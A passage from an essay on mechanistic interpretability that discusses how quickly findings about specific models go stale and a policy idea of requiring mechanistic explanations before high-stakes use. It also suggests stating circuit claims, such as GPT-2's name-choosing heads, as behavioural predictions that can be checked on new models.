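Biologists also find that different animals produce the same behaviour in different ways, as Marder's crabs do. But next year's crabs will be much like this year's, so findings about them stay useful for longer. Researchers can keep an old network's weights and study them indefinitely, but the results matter less to safety once people stop using the network.

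Kästner and Crook suggest that slow research could even be an advantage, because governments would have more time to react if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before companies used a model in high-stakes settings. This is an argument about policy, and such a requirement would not make the explanations easier to find.

Researchers can keep their findings useful for longer by describing them in a way that others can test on the next model. A claim about the ninth head in layer 9 of GPT-2 doesn't clearly apply to a model with different layers. But if models choose a name by ruling out the repeated one, an extra mention of the right name should cause more mistakes, and anyone can check that in a new model within minutes. If the mistakes don't increase, the new model probably uses a different method. Researchers still have to look inside if they do, since another method might make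 the same mistakes.
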